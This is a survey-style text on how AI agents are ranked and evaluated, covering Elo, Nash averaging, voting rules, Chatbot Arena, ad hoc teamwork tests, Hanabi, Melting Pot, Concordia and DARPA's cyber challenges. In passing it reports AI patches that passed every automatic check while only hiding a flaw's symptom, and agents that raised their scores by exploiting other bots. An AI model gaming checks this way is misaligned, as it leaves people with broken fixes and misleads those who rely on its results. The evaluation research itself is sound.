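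Copies can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent. With ten copies of B in the field, Elo ratings imply that A would beat C only 63 per cent of the time. Near-copies are common in AI contests because a developer may enter several versions of one model.

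### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues, at Google's DeepMind laboratory, proposed treating the table of results as a game. Two imaginary players each choose an entrant, or a random mixture of entrants. A player's payoff is the log-odds of their entrant winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match and about 2.2 for a 90 per cent win rate. This game is zero-sum, and its Nash equilibrium is a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most even one. An entrant's Nash average is its average payoff against that mixture.

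In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each entrant a weight of one third, and all three have a Nash average of 0. When the second C enters, the two copies split C's third. B still has a one-third chance of facing A, scoring −2.2, and a one-third chance of facing a copy of C, scoring +2.2, so its average remains 0, as do the others'. An organiser can therefore accept every entrant without duplicates deciding the order.

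One drawback of the method is that its ratings can jump when the data barely change, as a variation on an example from Balduzzi and colleagues shows. Suppose A beats B 82 per cent of the time, B beats C 82 per cent of the time, and A and C are almost level. If C wins 50.1 per cent of its games with A, the three form a cycle and tie. If A wins 50.1 per cent instead, a difference too small to detect in any realistic number of matches, A beats both others and takes all the weight in the equilibrium. B's rating then depends only on its poor record against A, so B drops from a share of first place to a distant last.

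Lanctot and colleagues, also largely at DeepMind, found another drawback when they applied the method to tasks instead of opponents. In this version, one imaginary player chooses among the agents and the other chooses the tasks on which they do worst. With eight agents and 54 Atari video games, the equilibrium gave weight to only four games. After the researchers added human scores and an agent that moved at random, only one of those four still had any weight. The method also requires scores on a common scale and does not let the evaluator treat some tasks as more important than others.

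### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues instead borrowed from voting theory. They treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Scores from different tasks don't need a common scale, because only their order within each task matters. Evaluators can also give important tasks more votes.

They then have to choose a voting rule. Some rules always elect the entrant that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one (a Condorcet winner). Hyperborean08 was a Condorcet winner in the 2008 no-limit poker event. Other rules guarantee that if two separate batches of games produce the same winner, the combined batch will too. No rule that picks its winner without using chance can guarantee both.

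Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, a rule that avoids this conflict by assigning probabilities to the entrants. It resembles Nash averaging, but its payoff is the number of votes by which one entrant leads another. It gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and copies of C share C's third. To get a full ranking, the evaluator removes the winners and runs the rule again on the rest, whereas the poker contest eliminated the losers.

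Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that voting discards the size of a win. Tartanian2's rout of Ballarat would count the same as Hyperborean08's narrow lead over BluffBot. Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and the poker organisers evidently wanted to know both who won and by how much.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether voting rules predict results, using 31,049 online games between human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. They ranked the players on about nine-tenths of the games, predicted the finishing orders in the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits. Copeland's rule, which scores entrants by their head-to-head majorities, made the fewest errors. Approval voting, which here counted how often a player finished in the top two or three, also beat Elo, while Borda's rule, which awards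 points for each place, did worse. Neither Copeland's rule nor approval voting is immune to copies, so this experiment is no evidence that resistance to copies improves prediction.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, so it can't be used for the prisoner's dilemma or most of the exercises in which agents could cooperate. Other games, such as hi-lo, can have several Nash equilibria, and there is no obvious general rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues therefore replaced the Nash equilibrium with a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium.

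Imagine a coordinator who draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a distribution that everybody knows. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice and ignoring the coordinator. The deviation rating of an entrant x measures what a player would gain from such a commitment:

rating of x = average of (payoff from x − payoff from the coordinator's choice)

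The other players keep following the coordinator. At equilibrium nobody gains by deviating, so no rating is above zero. Many distributions usually qualify, so the method looks for one that minimises the largest gain from deviating. It fixes the ratings this determines, then repeats the process for the remaining entrants. Each step is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

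Marris and colleagues prove that, under deviation ratings, adding an exact copy of an entrant or a mixture of existing entrants leaves every other rating unchanged. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they make the same choice. Simple averaging put rock first in one field and scissors first in another with many near-copies of paper, while deviation ratings were equal in both. In a prisoner's dilemma tournament, the method would count any number of identical Southampton helpers as one program.

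One game-theoretic test of language models used August 2024 scores from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks. Two players each chose a model and a third chose a task. The first two competed for the higher score, while the third earned the gap between their scores and so favoured tasks that separated the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, each from a different developer, tied for first place. Each was strong at something the others were not, such as writing code or summarising. The tie doesn't help an evaluator who needs a single winner, but it may describe the models more accurately.

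The method also needs a payoff for every combination of choices. If agents can appear more than once, ten agents can fill the seats in a seven-player game in ten million ways. The proofs cover exact copies and mixtures, but not a new chatbot release that only resembles the previous one.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-known use of paired comparison in AI is the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A person types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model. The models never interact, so their ratings provide no direct evidence of how the models would compete or cooperate.

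The copying problem also applies to prompts. Marris and colleagues note that anyone can submit any prompt any number of times, so submitting many similar prompts that suit one model could inflate its score. Even without manipulation, the ratings reflect the interests of the site's users.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting a few favoured developers test several models privately and submit the score of only the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covered. Submitting only the best of several results violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that the sample is unbiased. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live site also produced gains from private variants.

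The operators disputed the analysis, replying that every developer was welcome to submit more models and that one developer's choice to run more tests did not make the system unfair to others. That addresses equal access, but even if every developer could test ten variants, the best of the ten scores would still be biased upwards.

The size of the bias depends on how much the variants differ. If ten variants were identical and each score had a margin of error of ±10 points at 95 per cent confidence, choosing the highest score would add only about 8 points through luck. A gain of 100 points requires either much noisier scores or variants that people like to different degrees. If people do prefer some variants, part of the gain is a real improvement in the model the developer releases, though the improvement may mainly be at pleasing Arena's voters.

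Even a few points can matter at the top of the board. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published these scores from Arena's overall ranking for 23–29 November 2026:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |

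The first three models are Google's, Muse Wonder is Meta's and Claude Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's. The leader's margin of error overlaps with the next model's, and its 7-point lead means voters would prefer its answer about 51 per cent of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.7, in tenth place with 1501, they would prefer the leader's answer 54 per cent of the time. The margins of error cover only chance variation in the votes, not the effects of private testing or an unrepresentative mix of prompts.

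### Playing the matches that matter

More matches narrow the margins of error, but language models are expensive to run, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of entrants. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle keep a ranking of 39 models up to date across ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and two team games in which copies of one model play together.

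Their scheduler starts with a target number of matches for each pair, usually 20 with each model in each seat. Every few minutes it fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results of one game and estimates its confidence, q, that it has a pair in the right order. Up to 95 per cent confidence, the target stays as it was. Above that, the scheduler keeps this fraction of it:

1 − (20 × (q − 0.95))³

A target of 100 matches falls to 78 at 98 per cent confidence, to 48 at 99 per cent and to zero at 100 per cent. The target rises again if later results reduce the confidence. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used about 96 per cent of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used about 16 per cent.

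The models played 147,015 matches, 61.7 per cent fewer than the planned 384,200. At list prices, this reduced the bill from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. The scheduler mistakenly counted each match in the team games as four results, so it stopped scheduling them too early. The reduction was 61.9 per cent in the eight two-player games, and the total reduction would have been at least 53.3 per cent if each team match had counted once. The percentages also depend on the original targets, which Plomecka and colleagues chose for practical reasons rather than by statistical calculation.

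Playing fewer matches is useful only if it doesn't change the ranking. Plomecka and colleagues could check this against a complete tournament only for chess, with 18 models and 6,120 games. When they replayed the scheduler on those records, it needed 1,462 games and found the same top five as the full tournament every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs did so in 55 per cent of runs.

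The overall ranking gives each game equal total weight, so that a game with many matches does not dominate. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026, 63 points ahead of the next model, which corresponds to winning about 59 per cent of the time. But five of the ten games are board games with no hidden information, so a model that is good at that kind of game gets credit for it five times.

Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking assumes a single strength for each model, with no cycles. The scheduler, which relies on the same assumption, can treat a pair's order as settled largely from their results against other opponents, and then stop scheduling the direct matches that might have revealed a cycle. Uneven scheduling can also have the same effect as entering a copy of a contestant. If C in the earlier example played twice as many matches against A and B, a Bradley-Terry fit would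 put B 144 points above A, exactly as if a second C had entered.

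## Tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, from 2010

In the contests described so far, a program usually faced unfamiliar opponents, but any teammates came from the same developer. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that works well with unfamiliar teammates on a task they can all contribute to. They called this ad hoc teamwork. They had in mind rescue robots that different groups bring to an earthquake, or old software that nobody can change any more. By 2022 the phrase had appeared in 464 papers, according to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022).

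Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two agents as teammates. The evaluator needs a set of tasks, a score for how well a team does each one, a minimum acceptable score and a pool of possible partners. Every partner must be competent, meaning that it belongs to at least one team from the pool that reaches the minimum on average. The evaluator then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task at random.
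2. Draw a random team of two or more from the pool that reaches the minimum on that task.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first agent in the empty place, run the task and add the team's score to that agent's total.
5. Do the same for the second agent, with the same teammates.

The agent with the higher total is the better teammate. The agents may know what kinds of partner the pool contains, but not which ones they will get.

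In a hypothetical task, two players each keep left or right in each of ten rounds, and their team earns 10 points whenever they match. The pool contains seven programs that always keep left and three that always keep right. Only matching pairs reach the minimum score. Of these, 21 pairs keep left and three keep right, so if each pair is equally likely, the remaining partner keeps left in 21 of 24 draws. The table gives the average scores of three agents with this pool and with its mirror image.

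| Agent | Seven left-keepers, three right-keepers | Three left-keepers, seven right-keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Always right | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Starts left, then copies its partner | 98.75 | 91.25 |

Which of the two rigid agents does better depends only on the pool of partners. The agent that copies comes first with either pool, because it loses at most one round while finding out what its partner does. Stone and colleagues said that their procedure shows which agent is better only "over the set of possible teammates".

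A good teammate may also have to give up points. Stone and Sarit Kraus studied an expert and a novice who take turns on slot machines and share the winnings. Suppose one machine always pays 10, but only the expert can use it. A risky machine pays 10 four times in five and otherwise nothing, and a safe one always pays 4. The novice picks whichever of these two has the better average so far. The risky machine paid nothing the one time the novice saw it played, so the novice prefers the safe one.

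With one turn left each, the expert could take 10 and let the novice take 4. If the expert plays the risky machine instead, the expert earns 8 on average, and four times in five the novice sees the machine pay out and switches to it. This raises the pair's expected total from 14 to 15.2, but a solo test would count the choice as a mistake because the expert's own expected score falls from 10 to 8.

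### Football with strangers

Stone and colleagues suggested trying the idea at RoboCup, an annual competition in which robots play football. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the contests that followed. Teams in the standard platform league all use the same model of humanoid robot and differ only in their software. In drop-in games, played five a side, the organisers tried to use ten robots from ten different teams. They announced the line-ups as late as they could and asked teams not to coordinate beforehand. The robots could send each other messages in a standard format, including their positions, where they had seen the ball and what role they intended to play. Six teams took part in 2013, 23 in 2014 and 27 in 2015.

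All five robots on a side share the result, so the organisers needed a way to score each one. In 2013 and 2014 they scored each robot by averaging its side's goal difference over all the games it was scheduled to play, including any it missed. A good teammate should improve the results of any side it joins, but it takes many games to detect this. In a simulated league, the goal differences settled only after about half of all possible team pairings had been played, while a real robot had between six and eight games.

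The organisers therefore added human judges. In 2014, judges could award 1 to 4 points for a useful pass and 1 to 3 for receiving one, and they deducted 2 for pushing a teammate. In 2015, the organisers replaced goal difference with points for wins and draws, and gave the judges' scores twice the weight of results. The judges came from the competing teams, often at short notice, and Genter and colleagues consider their scores only a rough guide.

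The correlation between the judges' ranking and the ranking by results was 0.83 in 2013, 0.36 in 2014 and 0.51 in 2015. Genter and colleagues interpret these correlations as a sign that the judges recognised a distinct quality, though noise in either ranking would also lower the correlation. The University of New South Wales won the main competition in both 2014 and 2015 but finished ninth in the drop-in contest both times. In 2014 the judges gave its robot their second-highest average score, but the teams it played on conceded slightly more goals than they scored. A Taiwanese robot came fifth in 2015 by finding the ball and kicking it, without using any information from its teammates.

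In 2014 and 2015 the five best drop-in players also formed a team and played the winner of the main competition. They lost 4–2 in 2014, a respectable result against a side that had conceded one goal in seven matches. In 2015 they lost 5–0, and several of them often went for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that these robots had learned to be wary of unreliable teammates and couldn't adapt to better ones. One match is weak evidence, but many robots in the pool sent wrong positions, so caution would have helped in ordinary drop-in games.

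### Hanabi and private conventions

Simulated games are easier to repeat. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players share one score, up to 25, for building five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5. A player can play a card, discard one or use up a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order.

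Hints are scarce, so it helps to give them extra meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), one player hints "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. Programs that train together can settle on such codes by trial and error, but unfamiliar partners have no way of knowing them.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four variants of SAD, a leading training method. The agents differed in their random starts and neural network designs.

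| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have similar self-play scores, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one failing pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction, an extra training task in which agents predict whether a card is playable, helped by encouraging them to act on what they knew about the cards.

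Other-play changes the training more directly. Before each game it relabels the colours at random, separately for each player, so a code that depends on one particular colour stops working. If J is the expected score and φ is a relabelling, it looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximises

average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game of ten levers. Two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but two that trained separately pick the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11 points. Agents trained by other-play choose the 0.9 lever, the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

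Other-play doesn't remove every code. One agent used all colour hints to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with a bot trained by other-play and card prediction, and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so cross-play with such similar agents was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

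Later methods have nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play. In three-player Hanabi, agents in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) scored 20.52 with copies of themselves and 20.41 with agents trained separately by the same method. The agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also does about as well in cross-play as in self-play. But the *Off-Belief Learning* agents scored only 13.10 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players, slightly more than the 12.18 scored by agents trained by other-play. A small gap shows that separate runs of one training method produce agents with compatible habits, but these agents may still play poorly with other partners.

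*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had proposed a test closer to that of Stone and colleagues, using partners that the agent's training method did not produce. The agent studies ten games a held-out team has played by itself, then replaces one of the team's members for a single game. The evaluator wipes the agent's memory and repeats this at least 1,000 times per team. In June 2025, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reported that researchers still had no standard way to test Hanabi programs with people, and named the choice of partners as a central issue.

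### Melting Pot

Teammates in Hanabi and robot football have the same goal. DeepMind researchers extended testing with unfamiliar partners to mixed-motive and competitive games in a suite called Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority among other drivers or most of the traffic, so it has to test for both.

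Each test combines a simulated world, called a substrate, with a background population of bots. The agents under test are the focal population. Developers can train their agents in the world for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the background bots before the test and can't learn during it. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background bots, which shows whether the habits they formed together still work when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents usually have to recognise and follow the bots' conventions. Another mode fills every place with copies of one agent to show what happens when everyone behaves that way.

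*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor test with 16 players and 348 berry plants in three colours. Twelve of the players are background bots that plant green. The other four are the focal agents, which get 2 points for each red berry and 1 for any other. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 × b, where b is the number of plants of its colour. That is 0.00058 if the colours are equally common and 0.00174 if all the plants are green. If a focal agent's share of the harvest stays the same, an all-green field gives it 3 points for every 1.33 it would get from an equal mix. It therefore earns more by accepting the majority's choice than by trying to keep the colours mixed.

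The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone:

score = total reward of focal agents / number of focal agents

If the four visitors earn 20, 25, 25 and 30 points, their score is the average, 25, regardless of what the twelve bots earn. To compare different games, the researchers rescale this score so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained on that test. If the worst agent scores 5 and the best scores 45, a score of 25 becomes (25 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.5.

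To build a background bot, a designer decides how it should behave, rewards it for that behavior in training and checks the result in 10 to 30 trial games. In a game about keeping a river clean, for example, one bot cleans only when others do. Because training greatly reduces the designer's work, the suite could grow from about 85 tests in 2021 to more than 250 in 2022.

Leibo and colleagues found that some agents did well in training but badly with strangers. In two of the games, agents trained on a reward shared by the whole group learned only to cooperate, because everyone they met in training also cooperated, and defectors exploited them in the tests. But in the river game, only agents trained on a shared reward did significantly better than chance.

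A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent cooperates. In one cooking test, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. In a game about collecting coins, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents looked good after rescaling, though none had learned to cooperate. An agent can also raise its main score by exploiting the bots, since that score ignores their rewards. Leibo and colleagues propose measuring the background population's rewards as well, to reveal harm to others. They don't use this as the main score, partly because everyone's rewards in a zero-sum game always add up to zero.

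### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 applied Melting Pot's method to language-model agents. (Davidson and colleagues describe their maze exercise as a test of ad hoc teamwork too.) Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Agents described in words what they wanted to do, and a game master, also run by a language model, decided what happened. There were five kinds of situation:

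- Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike, which raises wages only if enough of them join.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed only on their scaffolds. During two months of development, teams could test their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 new scenarios, with changed settings and unfamiliar background characters, again in resident and visitor modes. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone, so they used individual reward to measure cooperation. Some scenarios had uncooperative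 characters, to test whether agents would let themselves be exploited.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called rational_agent. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

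Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it needed. An average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each label a scenario had from among persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behavior. Smith and colleagues conclude that agents had particular trouble with persuasion and enforcing norms. But the data can't cleanly separate these abilities, because the only two kinds of situation that called for discouraging antisocial behavior, the strike and the reality show, also called for persuasion.

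The transcripts show weakness more directly. Participants complained that agents often said one thing and did another. In one haggling game, a seller said it had paid two coins for each apple, offered them at one and a half, and then suggested one and a quarter. The claim about what it had paid may have been a bluff, but it was unconvincing. A language model that summarised the game praised the seller's adaptability and cooperative intent, so such summaries are weak evidence of skill. Gemma 2 was also a small model even by 2024 standards, and the contest provides little evidence about how today's leading models would cooperate.

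### Who chooses the partners

The best five agents, along with the baseline, then played one another, and the order changed:

| Agent | Rank in new scenarios | Elo rating | Rank in final | Elo rating in final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| rational_agent | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |
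| megamind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |

Megamind came first when playing with the organisers' characters but last, below the baseline, when playing with its fellow finalists. Its lead over taehun_cgcal in the first phase was only 24 points, equivalent to winning 53 per cent of the time, so chance could have decided their order. In the final it trailed by 128 points, equivalent to winning about 32 per cent of the time. Voting methods ranked it fourth instead of last. The agents did not change between the two phases, so apart from chance, the change of partners is the most likely explanation for Megamind's fall.

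The organisers address this problem mainly through variety. Concordia's designers based their characters on common patterns of human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperation that depends on what others do. Melting Pot has hundreds of tests, and its developers intended to keep adding stronger bots as training methods improved. This variety prevents an agent from scoring well overall by suiting one kind of partner, and it reduces the effect of luck in the choice of any single partner.

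But the average still depends on how many tests of each kind the designers include. Adding ten scenarios with stubborn partners would favour agents that handle stubbornness well, much as extra copies of an entrant can change a rating. When Melting Pot expanded in 2022, the training method that had ranked last of the main three came first. Agapiou and colleagues mainly credit an improvement to that method, but they list the new scenarios as one possible reason another method fell behind. Their results can't separate the effect of the improvement from that of the new scenarios.

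Keeping partners secret prevents developers from tuning agents to them, but only until the organisers publish them. Melting Pot's bots are public, so its results depend on researchers not training against them. Using other entrants as partners, as Concordia did in its final, gives the organisers less control over the choice of partners and makes each score depend on who entered that year.

Evaluators can learn more by reporting a separate score for each kind of partner, as Melting Pot does for each scenario, and comparing an agent's scores. In the example of keeping left or right, changing the pool moved the rigid agents' scores by 75 points and the adaptable agent's by 7.5. These scores still don't measure how an agent would do with kinds of partner the test left out. When evaluators know who an agent's future partners will be, they can test it with those partners directly, as Hu and colleagues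 did at the board game club.

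## Contests of skill in hacking, coding, chess and poker, from 2016

In a direct contest of skill, the difficulty comes from the other entrants and rises as they improve, whereas Melting Pot and Concordia needed specially built characters to make their tests difficult. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised a direct contest in software security called the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven machines attacked and defended against one another without human help.

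### Machines that attacked one another

Each machine defended its own copy of the same programs. It could look for flaws, write an attack to prove a flaw was real, and repair its copy. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the system that won DARPA's next contest, points out that these were simplified programs in a controlled testbed.

In each round, a machine's score for one program was proportional to

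availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1, and fell if the program stopped working normally, ran slowly or used too much memory. The security score was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy of the program, and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals whose copies the machine attacked successfully.

Because the three numbers were multiplied together, a broken program scored zero, however secure it was. Installing a repair also took the program offline for a round. The table gives the total over ten rounds for a machine that attacks nobody, so its evaluation stays at 1.

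| | No rival succeeds | A rival would succeed every round |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 20 | 10 |
| Repair it at once, with no slowdown | 18 | 18 |
| Repair it at once, halving availability | 9 | 9 |

Even a perfect repair raised a machine's score only if rivals would otherwise have succeeded in more than two of the ten rounds. A clumsy repair lowered the score more than being attacked in every round. The scoring therefore favored machines that kept their repairs light and left a program alone unless an attack was likely. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won despite a fault that largely stopped it from acting in the later rounds. A machine in that state could still earn points for programs that kept running.

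### Side by side in 2025

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave the teams access to language models. The systems no longer attacked one another. In the final, which lasted about 143 hours, seven of the 42 original entrants separately analysed the same 53 projects (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

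Each system would have behaved the same way without the others, so the contest involved no interaction. The scores were linked only because the organisers tested every patch against all the teams' proofs, so a rival's proof could reveal that a patch was incomplete.

A proof that a flaw existed earned 1 to 2 points and a working patch 3 to 6. Judging correctly whether a warning from a code-checking tool was valid earned up to 1 point. Teams could also bundle findings about the same flaw, for up to 7 points if the links were right and a penalty of up to 7 if they were wrong. Except for bundles, the points fell by half between the start of a task and its deadline. The organisers then reduced a team's total on each project according to its accuracy there. The cut was negligible at 90 per cent accuracy, 6 per cent at 50 and 13 per cent at 40, which fits a multiplier of

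1 − (1 − accuracy)⁴

The formula is forgiving, since a team could be wrong half the time and lose little. The final scores, after these reductions, were as follows:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Warnings | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
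| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Most bundles paired a patch with the proof that had prompted it, so a good patch in effect earned points twice. Without the accuracy reductions, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits to second place by about 7 points. The reductions took 16.3 points off Theori's score, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few projects.

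Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori scored well early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software, though it had earned more points for proofs than any team except Team Atlanta.

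To separate skill from reliability, Zhang and colleagues ran a few standard techniques on each planted flaw in the laboratory. A single technique could find, or patch, about half of the 63 flaws. They concluded that a system that reliably applied such techniques would have finished in the top three. A low score in the final is therefore weak evidence that a team's methods were poor.

Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They found 86 per cent of the planted flaws, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier, but the projects and rules had changed. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before earning points for patching it. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

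DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the bounties companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total as $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, and shows that a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws patched, though the seven teams duplicated much of one another's work. Neither average includes the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

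DARPA has since released all seven systems as open source. Zhang and colleagues warn that outsiders will struggle to use them, because the teams built them for large cloud clusters and a small software project may have only one machine. No one has established how much the systems would gain from working together. The 54 flaws give a rough idea of their combined coverage, but that number is the sum of separate results. Team Atlanta combined methods inside its own system, using eight patching agents that stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch. Its rivals' systems kept crashing, so its margin of victory can't show how much this helped.

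Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could attack competitors' patches, which would restore part of the 2016 format. In their own tests, experts found that 20 of 53 patches by the coding agent Claude Code were wrong, even though all 53 had passed every automatic check. Some hid the symptom of a flaw without fixing its cause. Competitors trying to break the patches might have caught some of these errors.

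### A knockout and a league

Google and Kaggle launched the Game Arena platform in August 2025 with a three-day knockout chess event for general-purpose language models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists the eight entrants, including OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers seeded them by preliminary matches. The winner was o3, and Grok 4 was runner-up.

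Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* called the knockout an exhibition and said a separate league, in which every model played every other, would decide the rankings. Google planned more than a hundred matches per pair. The organisers later reported at least 40 per pair, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*.

A short knockout can easily produce the wrong winner. Suppose the strongest of eight models has a 60 per cent chance of beating any of the others, and the others are evenly matched. It must win three matches to take the title, which happens only 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6³). In a league with 40 matches per pair, it would win an average of 168 of its 280 matches, against 136 for each rival, and would finish first more than 95 per cent of the time. A knockout also ranks the lower places poorly. If the two best models meet in the first round,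 the second best can be eliminated in the same round as the weakest.

The formats can give different results even without luck, as total winnings and elimination did in the 2008 poker contest. In the 2025 chess contest, the two formats at least gave consistent results for the finalists. Chessdom reports estimated human-equivalent ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, a gap that implies an expected score of 84 per cent for o3.

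The models received the position as text and could not use tools such as a chess program. The software didn't list the legal moves or check a model's choice in advance. A model that proposed an illegal move could try again, but lost the game after four failed attempts at one move. Language models often made illegal moves at the time, so the ratings measured how well a model kept track of the board as well as how well it planned.

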